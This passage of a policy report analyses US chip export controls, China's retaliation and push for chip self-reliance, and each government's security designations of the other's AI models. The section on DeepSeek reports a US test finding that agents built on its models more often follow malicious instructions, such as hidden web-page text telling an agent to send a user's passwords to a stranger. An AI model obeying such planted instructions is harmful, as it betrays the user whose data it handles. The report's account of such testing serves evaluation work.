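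A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the data centre's customers. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach prohibited users. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for transactions among approved organisations. The rule also makes it harder for factories to produce advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt some Israeli companies.

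Alongside its tighter controls, the rule formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls it good news that data centres in allied countries can still use American chips. However, these data centres have to know much more about their customers.

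BIS also says some of this renting was already illegal. The October 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads that phrase as covering a Chinese company that uses more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But BIS had long told cloud companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the bureau for discovering a ban it says has existed since 2023. However, BIS makes that claim only about purchases by Chinese companies and by data centres that mainly serve them.

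It is too early to tell how strictly BIS will enforce the rule. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. BIS (2026) has published answers to common questions and instructions for claiming the recommender exemption, but by early December it had announced no penalties under the rule.

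Even a year without penalties would be weak evidence about enforcement, because these cases are slow. BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026 for shipments to a blacklisted Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. Under the rule, foreign companies also risk blacklisting, and countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions. Licence decisions will be informative much sooner than penalties. If BIS grants most applications, Chinese companies may keep much of their rented computing power despite the rule's severe wording.

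### How much computing China rents

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China would have computing power equal to 8.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027. Foreign cloud services would provide 2.8 million of that, or nearly a third, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. The estimate for 2026 is 4.6 million, with 1 million, or about 22%, from abroad. On these numbers, foreign cloud services would supply about 43% of the growth between 2026 and 2027.

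The institute used the estimate to argue for tighter limits on foreign cloud services, so it is best read as a projection of what would happen without those limits. The estimate also includes smuggled chips, which are very hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is also roughly a third of China's computing power, but a different third, because these chips are inside China. The November rule does little about them.

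Other estimates of the total suggest that such figures are at least plausible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a count of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on shipments and cloud access, with an estimate of 2.8 million based on Chinese AI companies' computing needs. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person who made the second estimate already knew the first and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

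If the projection is roughly right, the rule covers a large part of China's expected supply. Companies could still rent below the threshold, but replacing 2.8 million H100-equivalents that way would take about 3,700 separate blocks of chips. These blocks would also be poorly suited to training a large model, because connecting data centres to work as one would bring them back under the rule.

### A ratchet or a bargaining chip

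Many of the changes appear to tighten the controls further. The 2023 rule covered chips designed to avoid the 2022 rule, the 2024 rule added memory that China could have used in its own chips, and the 2026 rule covered the renting that earlier rules had not restricted. The controls have remained in place through two changes of president since 2018. A draft amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) calls semiconductor controls "a bipartisan priority across multiple administrations".

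But the US would not have released the H20 or the H200 if it only ever tightened controls. The 25% fee on the H200 is especially hard to explain on security grounds, since paying it does not make the chip less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The Institute for Progress, which rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20, argued that meaningful sales of it would be a substantial departure from the administration's strategy. Bargaining explains the suspension of the subsidiaries rule even better. The suspension followed a trade deal and had an expiry date, and BIS extended it in the same year that the two governments extended their truce.

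The timing of the November rule supports both readings. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule went against understandings between the two leaders (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). If Washington had meant to trade the rule away in Shenzhen, it could have delayed publication until after the talks. The rule instead took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, which makes a quick bargaining ploy less likely. However, the truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before existing data centres need their licences, so the two governments could still settle the matter before the rule does Chinese customers much harm.

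Washington has repeatedly changed its mind about which finished chips China may buy, but it has made no comparable reversal on memory and chipmaking equipment. The suspended subsidiaries rule is a partial exception, because it would also have covered equipment purchases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that Washington bans the sale of the H200's advanced memory to China separately, even though the H200 itself contains that memory. On this evidence, the ban on separate memory sales is a better guide to settled American policy than any decision about one of Nvidia's chips.

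### Who in Washington decided?

In its announcement of the November rule, BIS took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, wrote the rule and directed the work on it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The Treasury's role makes the rule harder to interpret, because Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side in talks with China. The department may have wanted something to bargain with, or it may have written the rule to prevent others from writing a harsher one. The public record doesn't settle this. The Treasury, rather than Commerce, drafted the toughest measure of the year, so observers could not have predicted its source by assuming that the Treasury was friendly to China and Commerce hostile.

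The scandal that ended Jensen Huang's time at Nvidia days earlier may also have affected the rule's timing. Huang was the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, and Stanciuc reports that calls for tighter controls grew after the scandal. But lawyers had long expected a rule of this kind, and officials could hardly have written its 132 pages in a few days. The scandal probably weakened opposition to a text that already existed. If so, the rule's date is poor evidence of the message the White House wanted to send Xi.

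The same divisions could affect enforcement. BIS has to process licences and investigate violations under a rule that it publicly said others wrote. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to have that power. Slow or lenient enforcement might therefore reflect the agency's reluctance or doubts about its legal powers, and would not by itself show that the president had decided to ease relations with Beijing.

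### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to cloud computing. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law as of mid-November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

Several other proposals would leave the president less discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, roughly as it can with arms sales, and a House committee approved it in January 2026. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location, to make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these appears to have become law.

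In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators left it out of the final text. A milder requirement later appeared in the H200 rule, under which sellers must show that exports will not reduce supply to American customers. The administration could drop that condition by issuing another rule, whereas repealing a law would require Congress to act.

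Members of Congress introduce far more bills than they pass, so a new chip bill is weak evidence that the rivalry is hardening. A chip law would be much stronger evidence, especially if it took away the president's power to license sales, because American negotiators would then have fewer concessions to offer.

### Do the controls achieve their purpose?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits what China can do with AI, including in weapons and intelligence work, and that China cannot yet make enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030, partly because Nvidia can use manufacturing processes that Huawei cannot. The Institute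 for Progress expects no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

The strongest argument against the controls compares AI models instead of chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but it also found that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews. If such a large advantage in computing power produces such a short lead, it is reasonable to question whether the controls justify the lost sales and the strain on relations with Beijing.

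Supporters of the controls point to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The institute attributes part of China's success to this method. It lets a laboratory copy what a leading model does with much less computing power than the original developer needed, but only once the leading model is available. Supporters also argue that comparing the countries' best models leaves out how many people or AI agents each country can serve with them. That number depends directly on chips, and it matters more as AI does more work. Both arguments are reasonable, but they mean that the controls mainly limit how widely China can use advanced AI and do less to stop China from building it.

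Critics also say that the controls push China to replace American chips permanently. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* describes China as willing to accept slower, less efficient chips in return for control over its supply, and to build factories before they make commercial sense. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese-made chips will make up more than half of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026. Huawei has also brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by nine months, to early 2027. Companies that rewrite their software for Chinese chips have less reason to return to Nvidia if Washington relaxes the rules.

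The best answer to these critics is that China wanted independence long before the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing adopted a plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, four years before Washington began tightening controls. Selling China more American chips might slow that effort but would probably not end it. Goldman Sachs found that Chinese chips deliver only 10–30% as much computing per unit of power as imported ones, and cost two to four times as much for the same computing. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman respond to a claim by Huang, then head of Nvidia, that China was "right behind us". They find real progress but say that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

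The 2014 plan shows that China's ambition predates the controls, but the controls may still have affected its pace. A Chinese cloud company that could buy any Nvidia chip would have little commercial reason to accept a worse one, whatever the government planned. The controls probably reduce China's computing power for several years while giving its chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. People who expect the most consequential advances in AI before 2030 will care more about the lost computing power, while those who expect a contest lasting decades will care more about the boost to Chinese chipmakers.

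## Chinese retaliation and self-reliance

Beijing has answered American chip controls by restricting exports that American industry needs and by pushing Chinese companies to manage without American technology. Retaliation gets more attention because it usually comes with a date, a target and an angry statement. The push for self-reliance often takes the form of guidance to data-centre builders or conditions on new factories, and Beijing kept adding such rules after agreeing to a trade truce.

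### Matching Chinese measures with American ones

CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* pairs each major American chip rule from 2022 to 2024 with a Chinese restriction on minerals. The table adds later cases.

| American action | Chinese measure | Delay | Did Beijing state the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, July 2023 | About nine months | No; CSIS infers it |
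| Chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Limits on graphite exports, 2023 | Weeks | No; CSIS infers it |
| Chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, 3 December 2024 | One day | Nearly |
| Chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Antitrust case against Nvidia, December 2024 | Days | No; analysts infer it |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths, April 2025 | Under a month | No; reporters infer it |
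| Subsidiaries rule, 29 September 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | Ten days | Partly |
| Port fees on Chinese ships, from 14 October 2025 | Port fees on US-linked ships | Announced before the US fees began | Yes |
| Product bans and forced-labour sanctions, mid-2026 | Drone controls and blacklistings, 5 August 2026 | Weeks | Yes |
| Limits on foreign robots, July 2026 | Export licences for advanced robots, 30 November 2026 | Four months | No; reporters infer it |
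| Remote-access rule, 16 November 2026 | None announced by 1 December | | Threat only |

The 2023 licences are the least certain case of retaliation. CSIS describes them as retaliation, but it also calls the December 2024 ban the first Chinese mineral restriction to respond directly to technology controls. The nine months between the US controls and the licences are long enough for Beijing to have had other reasons.

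The December 2024 ban is a much clearer case of retaliation, although Beijing stopped just short of calling it that. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which imposed the ban, gives national security and non-proliferation as its reasons and does not mention chips. According to Global Times, a ministry spokesperson complained the same day that Washington had abused export controls and put Chinese companies on sanctions lists. Global Times did not itself call the ban a countermeasure to the previous day's chip rule, but the Chinese experts it cited did.

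Beijing was similarly ambiguous in October 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* called the new rare-earth controls "normal actions" to refine China's own system, then listed the American rule on subsidiaries among recent measures that had harmed China. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman presented the controls as partly a response to that rule. The ministry was far more direct about its port fees, which it called countermeasures and "passive defense".

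This ambiguity is useful to Beijing. If Beijing says a measure is a response to a particular American rule, it implies that it will drop the measure when Washington drops the rule. Citing non-proliferation instead avoids that commitment, so Beijing can keep the measure or trade it away.

Chinese officials seem to have prepared even their quick responses in advance, so American actions probably explain the timing of these measures better than their content. A new Chinese list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the minerals ban. The October 2025 controls came in six separate proclamations, which would have been hard to write in ten days.

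The October 2025 controls also reached much further than earlier ones. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2025) would require companies anywhere to get Beijing's approval to export certain goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, including some chip and AI components made outside China. Washington had used the same legal method against Huawei in 2020. In *China's rare-earth restrictions aim to beat US at its own game* (Swanson and Tobin, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell says China has learned to "take a leaf from the US playbook". On 10 October, the day after Beijing announced the controls, Washington threatened a 100% tariff and controls on critical software.

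### Pressure on American companies

Beijing has also used its regulators against individual companies. According to Fortune (2025), China's antitrust regulator opened a case against Nvidia days after the December 2024 chip rule, over the company's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker. The regulator announced a finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid. Analysts saw the announcement as both a protest against export controls and an attempt to gain leverage in the talks.

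The case may also have had a legal basis. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025) describes China revisiting its approval of an American chipmaker's merger because the company had promised to keep supplying Chinese customers and then failed to do so. American export controls had prevented it from supplying them, so it could not satisfy both governments.

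Most of the other targets are less prominent. In October 2025 Beijing blacklisted TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them (Geopolitechs, 2025). In August 2026 it blacklisted Compliance Testing, an American laboratory that in Beijing's view had helped the US telecommunications regulator act against Chinese products. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling that month's measures "generally restrained" and threatening further measures if Washington added restrictions. The measures were restrained compared with what Beijing could do to a company such as Nvidia.

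### How the truce suspends measures

Trump and Xi agreed to the trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Washington paused its subsidiaries rule and some tariffs, and Beijing paused the rare-earth controls it had announced that month. China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025).

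The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. Beijing's notices only suspended them for fixed periods. Beijing was to keep the older rare-earth controls of April 2025 but issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once.

| Chinese measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
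|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth, battery and industrial-diamond controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | Never suspended | In force |

The governments agreed on the first extension at trade talks in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US extend Kuala Lumpur trade arrangement to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry hoped to settle a further extension before year-end. Beijing formally renewed the rare-earth pause on 9 November, as Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports.

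Beijing can also slow exports without ending a suspension, because it still decides on licences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) says American officials have repeatedly complained that Chinese rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller quantities than expected. Slow paperwork could explain some of this, but deliberate, quiet pressure would probably look much the same.

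### The minerals ban from start to finish

China's December 2024 notice prohibits exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. It also bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", and requires stricter checks on graphite. The notice threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes the restricted Chinese goods to an American buyer. WilmerHale identifies this as China's first such ban on resale through third countries.

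CSIS judged the ban largely symbolic at the time. Chinese customs had recorded no shipments of unprocessed gallium or germanium to the United States in the previous year, because the 2023 licensing rules had already stopped them. Chinese antimony shipments had fallen by 97% after restrictions earlier in 2024. However, Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) attributes American shortages to the ban and reports that some companies rerouted supplies through third countries. Both accounts may be partly right, since a ban on resale could have closed routes that the licensing rules left open.

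CSIS cites a US Geological Survey estimate that the American economy could lose $3.4 billion if China completely cut off gallium and germanium. That is only about 0.01% of national output, but the losses would fall on makers of chips and weapons, who have few other suppliers. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

On 9 November 2025, Beijing suspended the second clause until 27 November 2026. On 24 November 2026, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the first clause, on military users, stayed in force throughout. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stresses that Beijing extended the suspension but did not eliminate its export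 controls. Civilian buyers still depend on Chinese licences.

A suspension with an end date preserves the threat because the ban returns unless officials act. If Beijing had repealed the ban, reimposing it would mean issuing a new one and taking responsibility for a hostile act. With a suspension, it can let the deadline pass and blame Washington for failing to agree on an extension. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* makes this point about the November deadline, when China could have retaliated by doing nothing.

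The date also affects companies. An American manufacturer of fibre-optic cable with a licence can buy Chinese germanium until late January, but would be unwise to drop a more expensive supplier elsewhere. The first suspension lasted just over a year and the second lasts two months, so American negotiators will face the threat again almost at once. The minerals suspension also outlasts the main truce by 17 days, so if talks fail on 10 January, Beijing can still threaten to let the minerals suspension lapse.

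The threat weakens with use, however. A suspension gives buyers time to stockpile, and if its end date is published, they know how long they have. The Standard's *Washington’s excess-capacity dragnet* (2026) argues that Beijing knows this, and cites a $10 billion American stockpile and a 54-nation minerals group that Washington launched in February. It still predicts that China's hold on rare-earth refining will last at least another three to five years.

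Without the November extension, the ban would have returned automatically, so someone in Beijing had to approve the extension eight days after Washington published a severe chip rule. That makes it better evidence of goodwill than an absence of retaliation would be, though two months is a small concession.

### Managing without Nvidia

On the day of the minerals ban in December 2024, four Chinese industry associations urged companies to be cautious about buying American chips. According to WilmerHale, the internet association advised its members to find suppliers in other countries and prioritize chips made in China. The advice was not binding, but Beijing later imposed requirements.

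The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists several measures that followed the Busan meeting. On 5 November 2025, six days after the meeting, Beijing issued guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. On 30 December, it required chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese equipment when they add capacity. Neither measure punishes an American company for anything Washington did, and the article gives no expiry date for either.

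Beijing has also limited purchases by private companies. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures, easing key flashpoint* (2025) reported in November that the government had barred China's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% a few years earlier to almost nothing. American export controls caused part of that fall, but Washington had agreed in July to license sales of Nvidia's H20, so Beijing was blocking a chip that its companies could otherwise have bought.

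The same policy makes demand for the H200, which Washington began to license in January 2026, harder to interpret. Chinese engineers may still want Nvidia chips even if demand for licensed H200s is weak, since their companies also use rented and smuggled ones. A company might decline a licensed H200 because officials want it to buy Chinese chips, or because it fears that Washington will change the rules again. The American fee and sales cap also make the purchase less attractive.

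Investors seem to expect American controls to help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the November 2026 rule, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while shares in China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, rose by as much as 9%. One day's prices are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the critics' argument that each new control gives Chinese factories more customers.

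### The Manus case

Self-reliance also means preventing American companies from buying Chinese AI companies. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that can carry out long tasks such as market research and coding. It then moved its headquarters to Singapore after an investment led by the American firm Benchmark. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

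Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus in January 2026, and in March they stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the purchase, although it had already closed. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* says that Manus had moved its core team to Singapore. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing The New York Times, places Manus's development teams in Beijing and Wuhan. The location matters because Beijing claimed authority over the technology on the grounds that people in China had created it.

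A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to build leverage before the May summit, since a completed purchase is hard to unwind. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, a month after the summit. In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and that some users might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Beijing could have traded the order away in May but enforced it, which suggests that leverage was not its main purpose.

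IBTimes UK reports that American investors now need Beijing's approval to put money into major Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. Duncan Clark, a consultant and early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some may therefore start their companies elsewhere, which would hurt the industry Beijing is trying to protect.

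### Restraint after the November chip rule

On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington published its rule on remote access to chips, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Business Times describes the truce as resting on a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions and China kept minerals flowing. By that account, Washington had broken its side. Beijing still extended its suspension of restrictions on mineral exports a week later, and a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines ordered 50 Boeing jets.

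By 1 December the ministry had announced no direct reply. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reports that the ministry included the chip rule in a long list of complaints that day. The ministry's threats give little indication of what it will do. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that in October it promised unspecified "necessary measures" over American sanctions on five companies linked to a former Google engineer. It used the same phrase in November about new tariffs.

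Some analysts see this restraint as a sign that tensions are easing. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore, quoted in The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*, thinks both sides want a deal and that China "definitely does not want to fight another trade war". Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry's academy, told Global Times that the minerals extension could be seen as continued goodwill.

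Zhou sounded more guarded when speaking to Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Straits Times. Zhou said China still had many options and was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further. Brian Wong of Hong Kong University called the approach "calibrated patience".

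In The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026), Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Xi has a strong incentive to keep relations stable until the Communist Party congress in October 2027. Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia on 23 November, after Trump lobbied for it, may also have encouraged restraint. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Beijing saw the return as proof that Trump still favours selling technology to China. Wilder accepts that Beijing had probably planned the minerals extension before then, and Zhao denies that the extension was a reward.

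Beijing's actions during the truce are stronger evidence of preparation than its statements in November. In April 2026, China's State Council issued regulations allowing action against foreign governments and companies that disrupt Chinese supply chains or apply their own laws abroad. On 30 November, Beijing announced export licences for advanced humanoid robots, a market in which Chinese companies made 97% of shipments in the first three quarters of the year. Bloomberg described this as retaliation for American limits in July. But Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, quoted in The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), says China is "systematically identifying and controlling" technologies in which its companies play a key role. The commerce ministry says its new laws are defensive and do not target any country.

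Beijing probably wants calm through 2027 and a stronger position afterwards. This explains its actions better than an easing of the rivalry does. It would have had little reason to renew the minerals suspension if it were ready for a confrontation, and it would have less need for new legal weapons if it expected relations to improve.

China's suspension of its minerals export ban expires in January, three weeks before existing foreign data centres need American licences for their Chinese customers. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to extend the suspension before it has seen much enforcement of the licence requirement. Another short extension would suggest that it is still waiting. A longer extension, or a repeal of the ban, would be much better evidence of easing.

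### Which is the stronger sign of hardening?

China's push for self-reliance is a stronger sign of hardening rivalry than its retaliation. Beijing's most dramatic retaliation, the October 2025 rare-earth controls, lasted about three weeks before the two presidents agreed to suspend them, and the controls helped to produce the truce. The data-centre guidance came after the truce and did not depend on what Washington did next. It also continues to hurt China by making its companies use worse chips, so it is unlikely to be mere leverage. As Chinese companies adapt to domestic chips, Beijing has less to lose if relations with Washington break down.

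China's pursuit of self-reliance may be only weak evidence of hardening, because China might have pursued it anyway. Beijing planned a leading chip industry in 2014, before the current American controls, and many governments protect industries they consider strategic. Self-reliance might even calm relations, since China would have less reason to quarrel if it no longer feared losing its supply of chips. Retaliation, by contrast, can escalate within days, as the threat of a 100% tariff showed.

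This objection is convincing about China's general ambition and subsidies, but weaker about its decision to keep leading companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Industrial policy would normally let the country's best AI developers buy better chips while domestic factories caught up. Beijing accepted a handicap in AI to reduce its dependence sooner, which suggests that it expects American supply to remain unreliable. It might also have been protecting Huawei's sales or holding out for better chips. Allowing state-funded data centres to buy H200s would be stronger evidence of easing than another two-month suspension of the minerals ban.

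## When each government calls the other's models a security threat

Governments can stop chips and minerals at the border, but an AI model is a file or an online service that people can often reach from anywhere. Since early 2025, Washington and Beijing have each described some of the other country's models, or the companies behind them, as national security threats. A security designation is any statement, listing or order of this kind. Some designations are social media notices that nobody has to obey, but one in June 2026 led a company to switch off two products worldwide the same evening.

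### How much force a designation has

| Level | What it requires | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Nothing | US tests of Chinese models; US statements on distillation, April and September 2026; Chinese notices on relay services and Claude Code, June and July 2026 |
| Ban on government devices | Officials must stop using a product | Bans on DeepSeek in the United States and elsewhere |
| Company listing | Limits on certain business with the company, mostly government contracts | Pentagon list of Chinese military companies; Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic |
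| Binding order | Nobody may do a certain thing without official permission | Commerce Department order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 |

The only binding order in the table applied to an American company's models, so a designation's legal force is a poor measure of hostility towards China.

Rivalry is only one possible reason for a designation. If officials have found a real flaw, they can usually say which product has it and can drop the warning once the company fixes it. If the reason is rivalry, the maker's nationality matters most and a fix changes little. If the reason is commercial, competitors have often asked for the designation and stand to gain from it. Most cases involve a mix of these motives.

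### DeepSeek and the official tests

Within days of DeepSeek becoming widely known in January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use the company's products, and Texas banned those products from state devices. Aaj News' *US orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek* reports that many Western and some Asian governments have barred officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy.

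The privacy concern is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app and website, because whatever users type goes to a Chinese company. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) quotes a 2017 law that obliges all Chinese organisations to assist national intelligence efforts. The concern is much weaker for someone who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on their own computer, because the text can stay on that computer. Many of the governments that banned DeepSeek have no leading AI company to protect, so a commercial motive is unlikely, but many are American allies and may share the US government's suspicions.

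The US government has also tested Chinese models and published some of the results. Remler cites a finding that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Such an instruction might be hidden text on a web page telling the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Other researchers can download the models and repeat the test, so the finding is good evidence of a flaw. But weak safety training would have the same effect, so the finding is not evidence that DeepSeek wanted the flaw.

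Remler, a former State Department official who wants a tougher policy, complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models' release. That month, officials reportedly told the government's testing centre to pause publication. A government intent on discrediting Chinese models would probably have published more assessments, published them sooner, and not paused publication.

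### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a list, known as the 1260H list, of companies that it says support China's armed forces. It added Tencent in January 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026. All three are among China's most prominent AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*, the law barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies from late June 2026, and will stop it buying their products through third parties from 2027. A listing is not a formal sanction, and Alibaba and Baidu presumably sell the Pentagon very little. They are hurt more by the damage to their reputations and by the prospect of export controls or other restrictions, which listed companies have often faced later. Alibaba's American shares fell by about 1% that day and Baidu's by about 2%.

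The update came less than a month after Trump's visit to Beijing, and Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it a "post-summit reality check". But the Pentagon had decided much earlier. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) describes a letter in which a senior Pentagon official told Congress, about three weeks before the trade truce, that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on the list. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list that included both companies, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. The June date is therefore weak evidence that American policy hardened after the summit. The eight-month delay suggests that someone in Washington was willing to postpone a hostile act for diplomatic reasons, but not to give it up.

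The Pentagon's reasons had little to do with Alibaba's AI models. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the Pentagon found that Alibaba was affiliated with China's industry ministry and, indirectly, with the agency that supervises the country's state-owned companies. It also concluded that Alibaba contributes to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Remler would probably find this sufficient, since he argues that any company in China can function as an instrument of state power. But that argument applies to every company in China, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon lists only some of them.

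On 7 August, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing another listing from the June update, that of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. He found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. The ruling is preliminary and Alibaba's case rests on different facts, but it is still a reason not to treat a listing as proof of military ties.

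Alibaba sued in June and won a narrower victory on 26 October, when the judge stopped the government from denying contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba (Reuters, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba stayed on the list and is still challenging its designation. Baidu also rejected its listing, and no public report up to early December shows the Pentagon has removed the company.

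### The distillation accusations

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of building their models by distilling American ones, an accusation that American AI companies made first. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still attempting distillation.

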